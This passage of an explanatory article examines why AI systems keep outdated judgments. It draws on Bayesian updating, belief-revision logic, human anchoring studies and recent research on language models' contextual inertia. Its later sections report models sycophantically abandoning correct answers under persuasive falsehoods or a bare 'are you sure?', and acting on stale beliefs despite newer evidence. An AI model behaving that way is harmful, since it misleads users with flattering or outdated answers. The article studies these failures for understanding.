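# Stale classifications: when AI systems fail to revise a judgment after circumstances change

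## What a stale classification is and how judgments should be revised

A stale classification is a judgment about a person, place, task or situation that was reasonable when it was made, no longer fits the facts, and still guides what people or machines do. Record-keeping has always produced them. For example, a hospital file may list a drug the patient stopped taking last year, or a credit file may give the address of a demolished flat. AI systems add new ways to make such judgments and act on them. A language model, the kind of program behind most current AI assistants, can decide early in a conversation what it is dealing with and rely on that judgment for hours. An assistant with lasting memory can do the same over months.

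The definition excludes judgments that were wrong from the start, which are ordinary errors, although the cure is often the same. It also excludes outdated entries that nobody consults, which do no harm until somebody does. The remaining cases are hard mostly because people seldom mention that an old fact is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI assistants that remember their users, gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention the bicycle, but it means the assistant should no longer plan for a cycling commute.

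### Where revision can fail

Suppose an analyst has recorded a building as a military depot, and the building later becomes a clinic. Several things have to happen before anyone treats it as a clinic, and the old classification survives if any one of them goes wrong:

1. Nobody gathers the evidence. No one photographs the building again.
2. The evidence never reaches the judgment. New photographs exist, but in an office that does not maintain the list of depots.
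3. The evidence gets too little weight. An analyst sees people queueing at the door and takes them for soldiers' families.
4. Somebody believes the evidence and does not act on it. The analyst agrees that the building is a clinic, and next week's plan still treats it as a depot.
5. Nobody who has the evidence has the power to change the record. A nurse at the clinic knows the truth and has no one to tell.

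The five failures look alike from outside because each leaves an old judgment in force, but they need very different remedies. For example, more photographs will not help if the analyst explains them away, nor will a better analyst help if the nurse has no way to reach one.

AI assistants often believe new evidence but still act on the old judgment. The *STALE* test has 400 scenarios, each with an old statement by a user and a later one that implies the first is no longer true, both buried in up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of other conversation. The assistant gets three requests per scenario. The first is a direct question about whether the old state still holds. The second is worded as if it does, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third is an everyday request, such as a commute plan for the week, that mentions neither statement and goes wrong if the assistant relies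 on the old one. The best model that Chao and colleagues tested got 55.2% of all the requests right. Their own prototype, built to settle conflicts when it stores a memory, recognised the change 91% of the time but adapted its behaviour in only 32% of the everyday requests. In 67.8% of those failures, the new evidence was plainly visible to the prototype. Newer models now exist, so the scores may be out of date, but the gap between recognising a change and acting on it is the more interesting result.

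Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, offer a partial explanation. An open-ended answer can depend on an old belief without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may suit Seattle, where the user used to live, without naming the city as the user's home, so a checker that examines the answer claim by claim finds no false claim. In their trials, such checkers found 44% to 100% of stale premises when the question asked about the old state or presupposed it, but only 6% to 38% when the request was open-ended. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with persistent memory, reports the same gap for users' earlier corrections, which agents went against most of the time, even when they had retrieved them. The survey adds that few memory systems can record that a permission or an instruction has lapsed, so the only way to retire it is to delete it,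 which erases the history along with the error.

### How far evidence should move a judgment

In one *STALE* scenario, a user has grown used to life in Portland. The user later mentions that relentless dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. From then on, the test treats the belief that the user lives in Portland as invalid. Most readers would probably agree, but someone on a long visit to Arizona could write the same message. Evidence of change usually comes in degrees, and Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far it should move a judgment.

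The rule is simplest when it works on odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the judgment.

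The numbers in this depot example are invented, though the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised the same question about a real target record. If the original classification was right and 3% of such buildings change use each year, the chance that the record still holds after ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74%. That gives odds of 2.8 to 1 in favour of a depot. Suppose a new sighting is 20 times more likely if the building's use has changed than if it has not. The sighting divides the odds by 20, to 0.14 to 1, and the probability of a depot falls to about 12%.

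The same sighting should lead to very different conclusions depending on how old the record is:

| Age of the record | Chance that it still holds | The same chance after the sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 62% |
| 5 years | 86% | 23% |
| 10 years | 74% | 12% |
| 20 years | 54% | 6% |

Now suppose that the analyst ignores the record's age and starts from 99% because the original classification was careful work. The sighting cuts the odds from 99:1 to about 5:1, leaving the analyst 83% sure that the building is a depot. The analyst handled the sighting correctly but started from the wrong odds. Ignoring ten years of possible change inflates the odds 35-fold, and the sighting divides them by only 20, so it cannot fully correct the error. A colleague who saw only the final 83% might well think that the analyst had been stubborn about the new evidence.

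A steady rate of 3% is a simplification. In a city at war, dozens of buildings may change use in a month, and some change back. Few organisations know the rate for the things they classify, but a rough guess is still better than implicitly assuming it is zero.

The likelihood ratio must also allow for the reliability of the source, because analysts often have only somebody's report of a sighting. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010) set out how to do this in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*. Suppose patients are seen at the door of 80% of converted buildings and 4% of real depots, which gives the ratio of 20. The source reports patients nine times out of ten when they are there and one time in ten when they are not. The chance of receiving the report is then 74% if the building has changed use and about 13% if it has not, so the ratio falls from 20 to 5.6. The report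 leaves a 33% probability that the ten-year-old record is still correct, whereas a direct sighting would have left 12%. No report from this source can have a ratio above 9, however strong the evidence it describes. A small revision can therefore be the right response to dramatic news. Under-reaction means changing a judgment less than the evidence warrants, and over-reaction means changing it more. Telling which has happened requires some idea of how far to trust the source.

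### Revising a belief and updating for a changed world

Bayes' rule needs probabilities that record-keepers seldom have. Logicians have studied a coarser version of the problem, in which a belief state is a set of sentences that a person either holds or does not. The usual starting point is *On the logic of theory change* (1985) by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose initials gave the AGM model its name. Its core rules require a person to accept a new sentence and keep their beliefs consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. They should give up no more of their old beliefs than consistency requires, and if the new sentence conflicts with none of them, they simply add it.

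The demand to give up no more than necessary guards against overcorrection, which is easy to forget when the worry is stubbornness. Someone who learns that their car is no longer in front of the house should not also stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same demand to AI, saying that reliable evidence should change the beliefs, plans and actions it bears on and leave the rest alone.

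How many beliefs must be given up depends on how they are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob bases his belief about Smith on a further belief, that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob no longer does. Databases often store judgments separately, as Abe does. If "depot" and "no civilians inside" are in separate fields with no link between them, a clerk can correct the first and leave the second unchanged. The broken leg and the bicycle commute pose the same difficulty, since an assistant has to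 connect the two before one can affect the other.

The rule that new information must always be accepted is the most disputed of the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not implausible for someone to find certain statements so unlikely that nothing could convince them. Later models therefore let a reasoner reject new information. In one family, the reasoner accepts only inputs that count as credible, and in another, it rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. The dispute matters for AI because a system that gives in to every objection from a user would satisfy the original rule.

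Katsuno and Mendelzon raised a different complaint in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992, first presented in 1991). They argued that the AGM rules work when someone learns more about an unchanged world but go wrong when the world itself has changed. Aravanis (2021) retells their example in *Relevance in Belief Update*. You can see through an open door that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and the light is too poor to tell which. You send in a robot to move the book to the floor if it is on the table, and otherwise to do nothing. Afterwards the book is certainly on the floor. This does not contradict anything you believed, so the AGM rules have you add it to your belief that exactly one of the two is on the table and conclude that the magazine is on the table. But if the book was on the table, the magazine was already on the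 floor and is still there.

Their alternative, which they call update, takes each situation that might have been the case and changes it separately. If the book was on the table, both things are now on the floor. If the magazine was, nothing has moved. All you may conclude is that the book is on the floor. (Aravanis proves that Katsuno and Mendelzon's own rules are loose enough to let the jumping magazine back in, and adds a condition about relevance to keep it out.)

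The everyday term "belief revision" covers both correcting a judgment that was wrong from the start and updating one that was right until circumstances changed. The difference affects which other records need checking. Suppose new photographs show that a building recorded as a depot is a clinic. If it was always a clinic, someone misread the original evidence, and that analyst's other entries should be rechecked, whatever their date. If it became a clinic later, the analyst was right, and other entries of the same age in the same district are suspect, whoever made them. An organisation that corrects only the one entry will miss these other possible errors.

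Lang argues in *Belief Update Revisited* (2007) that the contrast between a fixed and a changing world is too simple. In Lang's example, Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob the mathematics lab on Monday. On Tuesday you hear that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads mathematics. You conclude that Bob resigned and Alice is still in post. Ordinary revision reaches the same conclusion, even though the world has changed twice, as long as every statement is dated and you assume that heads of labs normally stay on from one day to the next. Katsuno and Mendelzon's method does not, because it never uses later news to rule out an earlier possibility. It suits someone who predicts the effect of an action and gets no report back. People who keep records mostly observe changes that others make, so it makes sense for them to date every entry and keep the old ones.

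Boutilier had already argued in *Generalized Update* (1995) that routine changes of belief involve elements of both revision and update. In the depot calculation, for example, lowering confidence in the ageing record from certainty to 74% allows for change in the world, and weighing the sighting then revises that estimate.

### What experiments on people found

Much of the vocabulary for describing how AI systems handle new evidence comes from psychology, where three findings have been especially influential.

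Anchoring is the pull of an early number or answer on later estimates, even when it carries no information. In a 1974 demonstration, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. People who got 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who got 65 gave 45%. Paying participants for accuracy did not weaken the effect. People can also supply their own anchor. Two groups of school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The group that read the numbers in ascending order gave a median answer of 512, and the group that read them in descending order gave 2,250, apparently because the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. The true answer is 40,320. Unlike a number on a wheel,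 an old classification usually does carry information, so staying somewhat close to it can be correct. This makes anchoring harder to prove outside the laboratory.

Conservatism, in this literature, means revising in the right direction but not far enough. In the classic experiments, participants saw two bags of chips, one 60% red and 40% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter chose a bag and drew chips from it, and after each draw the participants judged which bag it was. Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), estimated that people needed two to five observations to revise their judgments as much as one observation warranted. An analyst this conservative, starting correctly from 74%, would still put the chance of a depot between 39% and 61% after the sighting, where Bayes' rule gives 12%. Edwards thought the main cause was that people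 understand each piece of evidence well enough but combine the pieces badly.

Corner and colleagues suspect that some of the conservatism was reasonable. Experimenters often told participants that the draws were random while actually picking chips by touch to get a particular colour. A participant who only half-believed the experimenter should have revised their judgment less than the textbook calculation prescribes. In the researchers' simulations, such distrust produces the familiar pattern, so it is a possible explanation, though not a confirmed one.

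Belief perseverance means continuing to hold a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked participants to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, an unfamiliar task, and gave them false reports of success or failure. The experimenters then explained that they had assigned the results randomly in advance. Participants still rated their own ability in line with the fake results, and observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, rated the participants the same way. Telling participants about belief perseverance generally removed their false impressions of themselves.

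Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, looked for the mechanism that keeps beliefs alive after their basis is discredited. They gave students two invented case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, had them write an explanation of the link, and then told most of them that the cases were fictitious. Students later estimated how many more risky choices successful firefighters make than unsuccessful ones. Among students who were never told the cases were fictitious, the two groups' averages were 66 percentage points apart. Among those who were told, the gap was still 37 points. Once people have explained a conclusion, their explanation keeps making it seem likely after its original basis is gone. These beliefs never had good evidence behind them, so they were not strictly stale, but the mechanism would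 work just as well on a belief that had once been true.

### Three views

There are three main views of why AI systems, and the organisations that use them, fail to revise stale classifications. One is that language models keep to their first answer and build on their own earlier output even after later information contradicts it, a tendency known as contextual inertia. Another is that models give way too easily, dropping correct judgments when a user merely objects, so some firmness is worth having. The third is that the fault lies mainly in records and procedures, which may never bring the new evidence to a person or system that could act on it.

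## The view that language models keep to their first answer

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each one from all the text before it. In a conversation, that text includes the model's own earlier replies, which the chat software feeds back in with every new message. On this view, stale classifications follow almost directly from the design, because an early judgment becomes part of the input for every later one, and the model tends to keep to it even after the user has supplied better information.

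The easiest way to test whether earlier text influences a model's answer in this way is to include text that should have no effect, such as a random number.

### Random numbers in the prompt

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment to six small language models. Each prompt gave a number, asked whether a quantity, such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo excluded the original question about African countries from the totals because the famous experiment might have appeared in the models' training data.

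Most earlier studies compared the answers that models wrote. Valencia-Clavijo instead calculated how probable each model found every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and averaged them:

expected answer = 0 × P(0%) + 1 × P(1%) + … + 100 × P(100%)

This can detect a shift that a single answer would hide. A model might write "30%" after both a low and a high number, even though the high number had made "50%" much more likely. Replacing 10 with 65 in the prompt raised the expected answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points across the six models. In the 1974 experiment, people's answers moved by 20 points, but on a single question, so the comparison is rough. Results also varied considerably between models, and a few of Llama-2-7B's estimates moved away from the number. All six models are very small by current standards, and one, GPT-2, dates from 2019. The study is therefore better evidence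 that the effect exists than of its size in current models.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the pathway inside a model through which a number in the prompt affects its answer. They used 100 estimation questions with nine possible answers each, and opened each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine showing a number. In one question the correct answer is 27 days and the slot machine shows 15 or 49. A control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs, so any difference came from the number rather than the mention of a slot machine. They tested two versions each of Qwen and Llama, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the answers of all four models moved towards the number. The effect was largest in the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions. Its expected answer fell by 14% of the range of options after a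 low number and rose by 20% after a high one, compared with 6% and 2% for Llama.

A language model has many components arranged in layers, and each passes signals to later ones. Owusu and colleagues ranked the components, and separately the connections between them, by how much they raised the anchor's answer relative to the correct one. They then ran the model on the control prompt, kept the signals in the top-ranked parts, and replaced the rest with signals from the prompt that contained the number. If the parts they kept carry the anchoring effect, the model should answer almost as if it had never seen the number. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the rankings of components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. Connections are finer units than components, which explains some of the gap. Even so, there seems to be no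 single biased component that an engineer could switch off.

About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high numbers, and connections identified with low numbers worked nearly as well for high ones. However, further training changes which connections matter most. For low numbers, the top 5% of connections in the original Qwen recovered 92% of the effect, but the top connections from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29% when used instead. An engineer who repaired the fault before further training would therefore have to check the repair again afterwards.

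*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026), an earlier paper that Owusu and colleagues summarise, found that susceptibility to anchoring depends more on confidence than on accuracy. Confident models could resist the number even when they were wrong, and unsure models remained susceptible even when they were accurate, so teaching a model more facts would not be enough to protect it. Warnings may not help either. In *CogBias* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried prompts meant to reduce a family of judgment biases that includes anchoring, and accuracy fell slightly.

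Experiments with random numbers can tell us only a limited amount about stale classifications. A model should ignore a random number, so one that resists it out of confidence has made no error. The worry about an old judgment is that the model will also resist relevant evidence.

### The model's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this at Google DeepMind. Their experiment relies on something that is impossible with people: they could get a first answer from a model and then remove all memory of it by deleting it from the transcript. It works like this:

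1. The model answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers record the answer and the probability that the model gave it, which they use as a measure of its confidence.
2. In the second round, the model sees the question again with its own answer, or with "xx" where the answer was.
3. It also learns what another language model answered and how often that model is right, from 50% of the time (no better than chance) to 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, opposes it, or is itself replaced by "xx".
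4. The model gives a final answer.

The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answers and accuracy. The main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. It answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of conditions. Without advice, it was right about three quarters of the time.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it could not see what it had said before, and in 13.1% when it could. Without advice, it never abandoned a visible answer. Opposing advice makes for a better test, since it gives the model some reason to reconsider. These are the rates at which four models then changed their answers:

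| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o is the exception. It changed its answer so often when given opposing advice that showing it its own answer made little difference. Without advice, though, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden from it and only 0.7% when they were visible.

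A model that changes its answer less often when it can see that answer may simply be avoiding pointless reversals, since the questions were hard and the models' answers were partly random, which made some of the changes noise. The overconfidence is harder to justify. With its answer hidden and no advice, Gemma 3 12B was almost exactly as confident as it should have been. Seeing its answer again gave it no new information about latitudes, yet made it overconfident by an average of 21 percentage points.

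Kumaran and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that Gemma was just copying the letter it had been shown. They gave it a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so its choices still depended on the question. The second was that anything written in the conversation outweighs what a model learned in training. To test this, they invented 400 cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer both appeared there. Gemma still changed visible answers about half as often as hidden ones.

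The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that another model had written the visible answer. Gemma then changed the answer in 33% of cases, about as often as when it saw no answer. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made Gemma more likely to change the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) provides similar evidence from a different method. It asked models how confident they were in an answer while presenting that answer as the user's. This change alone brought confidence closer to accuracy, with an improvement of up to 26%.

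### Too much weight on opposing advice

In the DeepMind experiment, Kumaran and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction. They compared the models with an ideal observer, who starts from the model's first confidence and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. Suppose the observer is 80% sure of option b, or odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. The advice has a likelihood ratio of 70/30 in favour of a, so the odds on b fall to 1.7 to 1. The observer should keep b, but with confidence reduced to 63%.

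With two options, the ideal observer changes its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma 3 12B, with its first answer hidden, gave in much sooner:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal observer switches when its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

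The first row is the most striking because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question does no better than chance, and the model was given the accuracy figure. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice raised it only about 10% more than it should have. After opposing advice, GPT-4o lowered its confidence 2.4 times as far as it should have, and the larger Gemma 3.4 times.

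When the first answer was visible, the two errors had opposite effects on confidence. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B ended up about 9 points overconfident and GPT-4o 25 points underconfident. Gemma 3 27B was off by less than 1 point because its two errors, both large, cancelled on average. Anyone who tested the 27B model only in this condition would wrongly conclude that it weighs evidence almost perfectly.

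These results complicate the view that models keep to their first answer. They suggest that a model does so most reliably when nothing openly contradicts that answer. Unfortunately, the evidence against a stale classification is often implicit, like the message about the broken leg.

Kumaran and colleagues later published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reporting that both tendencies extend from factual questions to reasoning tasks. But they tested models from 2024 and 2025, and better models may be less inclined to keep their own answers. Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found signs that this bias is weaker in larger models and stronger when an agent perceives itself to be in control.

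*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of more recent models, which were expected to become more confident over five turns of building on their own answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, mostly on open-ended questions, where its average fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual and technical questions, the models started at 98% or more, which left almost no room for a rise. The test also measured only stated confidence, not how the models would have treated contrary evidence. Still, the results count against any claim that building on earlier answers always makes a model more confident.

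### Conversations that reveal the facts gradually

Outside the laboratory, users more often supply facts bit by bit than present a rival answer with an accuracy rating, and a guess that was sensible at the start can stop fitting the facts. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this by splitting the instructions from standard tests across several messages. One is a maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but loses 2 every 15 minutes because they melt. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages, with the melting last. A model that answers just before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, which is reasonable given the facts so far. The melting makes the right answer five hours, because Jay gains only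 12 snowballs an hour.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving maths problems. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations, with another language model playing the user. Average performance fell from 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when it came in pieces. (They also give the average drop as 39%, apparently because they averaged differently.) Every model did worse, from a small version of Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even splitting an instruction across two messages lowered performance. The models did worse even though they could try more than once and a conversation ended as soon as they gave a correct answer.

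The researchers measured a model's performance in its best runs separately from the gap between its best and worst runs. The best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap grew a great deal. So the models could usually still solve the problem from the scattered pieces, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to long replies, in which models propose complete solutions too early, fill in missing details with wrong assumptions, and later rely too heavily on those failed attempts.

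Only the last of these is contextual inertia. Answering before having all the facts is a different fault, and combining information from several messages may be hard in itself. A more direct test is to keep the user's messages and remove the model's replies. If the model's earlier replies are causing its errors, its performance should drop little without them, and may even improve.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, did this with real conversations between people and chatbots. They gave four models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2, shortened versions of the history and had GPT-5 compare the resulting answers with those based on the full conversation:

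| What the model could see, besides the new message | Result compared with the full conversation |
|---|---|
| The user's earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the latest exchange | Often about as good |
| Only the user's earlier messages | Slightly lower quality, about equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The earlier replies in these histories came from whichever chatbot the person had originally used, not from the model being tested. When Huang and colleagues gave each model a history of its own replies instead, leaving those replies out often made no difference to quality.

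Part of the explanation is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation, so it hardly mattered whether the model had it in context. But in some cases the model's old replies made the new ones worse. One user asked for code that used a data-analysis method called UMAP, and three messages later asked for another method, t-SNE. With its earlier code in context, the model switched methods but kept a setting that belonged to UMAP, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier code, it got the new code right. The model had followed the user's explicit request to change methods but failed to update a detail that depended on the old choice.

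Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. They give examples but don't report how often it happens, so their study is better evidence that models can work without most of their own earlier words than that those words usually do harm.

### Tests that confirm the first guess

In the examples so far, someone else supplied the new evidence. An agent working on its own has to find it, and a model that favours its first guess may look in the wrong place. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason used on people in 1960. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, it states its best guess at the rule, proposes three new numbers, and learns whether they fit.

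Suppose the starting numbers are −9, 55 and −71. They are all odd, and the middle one is the largest, so either could be the rule. A model testing "all odd" might try 1, 7, 3, but a yes wouldn't show which rule is right, because those numbers fit both. A better test is 2, 8, 4, which doesn't fit "all odd". If those numbers fit the hidden rule, "all odd" must be wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues measured the ratio of proposed numbers that broke a model's current guess to those that fitted it. In Wason's study, people whose first announced rule was correct averaged 1.79, and those whose first rule was wrong averaged 0.24. Without special instructions, the models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly tested numbers that fitted their guess. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

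The ratio may not explain the success, because longer reasoning improved three Qwen models' results without making them look harder for evidence against their guesses. Qwen3-32B found the rule in 33% of games when it answered directly and in 41% when it reasoned at length first, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern.

The ratio can also make a model look more biased than it is, because numbers that fit a guess can still refute it. If a model's guess is "all odd" and it tries 7, 3, 1, but the real rule is that the middle number is largest, the answer will be no, which refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that later psychologists made this point about Wason's work, but they kept the measure because their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes tests that fit a narrow guess less likely to refute it.

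The rule never changes during a game, so no judgment goes stale in the strict sense. But the same habit would help a stale classification persist. An agent that has classified a building as a depot and checks only for lorries will probably see some even if the building is now a clinic, because clinics get deliveries too.

### Why a model's own words might carry so much weight

One likely reason is that a transcript doesn't record how confident the model was. If Gemma chooses option b with 55% confidence, the transcript contains "My answer is b", just as it would at 99%, so the model can't tell from rereading it how close the decision was. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model then relies on the visible answer in place of the evidence that produced it. A follow-up paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), concludes that a model's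 reported confidence depends more on what it has committed to than on whether it is right.

The answer's presence in the text cannot fully explain why models keep to it, since the same answer had no such effect when the prompt credited it to another model. Chat transcripts mark who wrote each passage, and models learn from human writing, in which people mostly stand by what they have just said. Models may well have learned to do the same. This is a guess, but it would explain why authorship matters. It would also distinguish this effect from the influence of a random number, which nobody in the conversation has endorsed. The pathways that Owusu and colleagues traced may therefore have little to do with how a model treats its own answers.

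If this mechanism is right, a model should be less likely to revise its answer after a long reply than after a short one, because a long reply leaves more supporting argument in the conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that long replies were among the causes of failure, although they did not test this mechanism directly. A model that has written three paragraphs in support of a classification is much like the students who had explained why risk-takers make good firefighters, except that the model's explanation is part of its input for every later reply.

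The mechanism also implies that people can weaken the effect without retraining the model, by hiding the earlier answer or changing who appears to have written it. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Sanz-Guerrero support this, and their results are probably the best reason to take the explanation seriously.

### When earlier work is worth keeping

One objection is that models need to see their earlier work. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, the user asks for references and then complains that "the second one is not working". A model that cannot see its own list cannot tell which reference the user means. Similarly, a coding assistant needs access to its earlier design decisions to finish a program over several messages.

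Earlier conclusions can also be good evidence. Suppose a model has spent an hour comparing documents and concluded that a contract is void. When the user asks a follow-up question, the model has no time to repeat that work, and its earlier conclusion is probably more reliable than any it could reach immediately. It should therefore rely heavily on that conclusion. In the latitude experiment, by contrast, the model could immediately repeat all the work behind its first answer, so seeing that answer again should not have influenced it. Most practical cases lie between these two, which makes it hard to say how much of a model's consistency outside the laboratory is a fault.

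Kumaran and colleagues mention similar arguments about people. Someone who commits to a choice no longer has to keep every possibility in mind, and can plan around actions they usually cannot undo.

Defenders of the view can accept all of this, because they object to how much weight models give their earlier output. They can also point out that models seem to need surprisingly little of that output. Huang and colleagues tried shortened histories with roughly an eighth of the text, and models often did just as well with them.

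That result may not apply to stale classifications. In ordinary conversations, few messages overturn an earlier conclusion, so an average over all of them is weak evidence of how models handle the ones that do. A one-sentence summary might also make revision harder. "The building is a depot" keeps the conclusion but omits the date, the source and any doubts, which a model would need to notice that the judgment was out of date. "Probably a depot, judging by one photograph from March" includes all three in only a few more words, which makes it much easier to revise.

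## The view that models give way too easily and that firmness has value

Models are known to apologise and change a correct answer when a user says it is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, and those who worry about it think models need more firmness. They can also draw on an older philosophical argument that an agent with limited time cannot get anything done if it reopens every question whenever something new turns up.

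### Talking models out of correct answers

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models of falsehoods. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful, keeping only those on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident. GPT-4o also wrote the misleading messages, which used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Each model received up to four in a row. After each message, the researchers asked the question again and read the model's answer from its probabilities for "yes" and "no". They kept this check out of the conversation so that it could not affect later turns. This detects models that reject an argument in their reply but change their answer anyway.

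| Model | Questions on which persuasion did not overturn a correct answer | Average turn at which the model gave way, across the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 3.2 to 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 49.3% | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 32.5% | 2.1 to 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7% | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 1.3 to 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5% | 1.1 to 1.4 |

Turns 5 and 6 mark answers that did not change after any of the four messages. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes after the first message. Larger models were not always firmer, since the larger Qwen did worse than the smaller one. Answers to medical questions were the easiest to overturn.

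Research on people suggests that stating an attitude repeatedly makes it harder to change, so Huang, Kwak and An also asked the models to give a confidence score with each answer. This lowered scores in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen 2.5-7B's score on the hateful posts fell from 61% to 5%, but Mistral's score on medical questions rose from 5% to 28%. The researchers suggest that the request may bring out hidden doubts, or that the extra task may interfere with answering, but they did not test either explanation.

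They then tried two remedies on questions that had already fooled each model at least once. The first was an instruction to maintain correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. The second was fine-tuning (further training) on 400 of the model's own failures, with responses that identified the rhetorical tactics. GPT-4o-mini held 60% of its answers before the remedies, 95% with the instruction, and 98.6% with fine-tuning. For Mistral, the figures were 36%, 72%, and 79%. Llama 3.3-70B improved from 13% to 39% with the instruction but only to 14% with fine-tuning.

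The 98.6% is less reassuring than it looks, because every message in the study argued for something false, and a model that never changed its answer would have scored 100%. The researchers checked that the fine-tuned models still answered most questions correctly before any persuasion, but they didn't check whether a user with good evidence could still correct them.

### When the user simply disagrees

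Models can change their classifications even when a challenge, unlike a persuasive message, contains no argument. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts the earlier FlipFlop experiment, in which simply asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested how models respond when a user disputes their answer to a short factual question. The user either said only that the answer was wrong or also supplied a replacement, which was either correct or plausible but false. Disagreement alone unsettled correct answers but almost never repaired wrong ones. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, asking several more times fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. But supplying a false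 answer also made the model abandon many correct ones.

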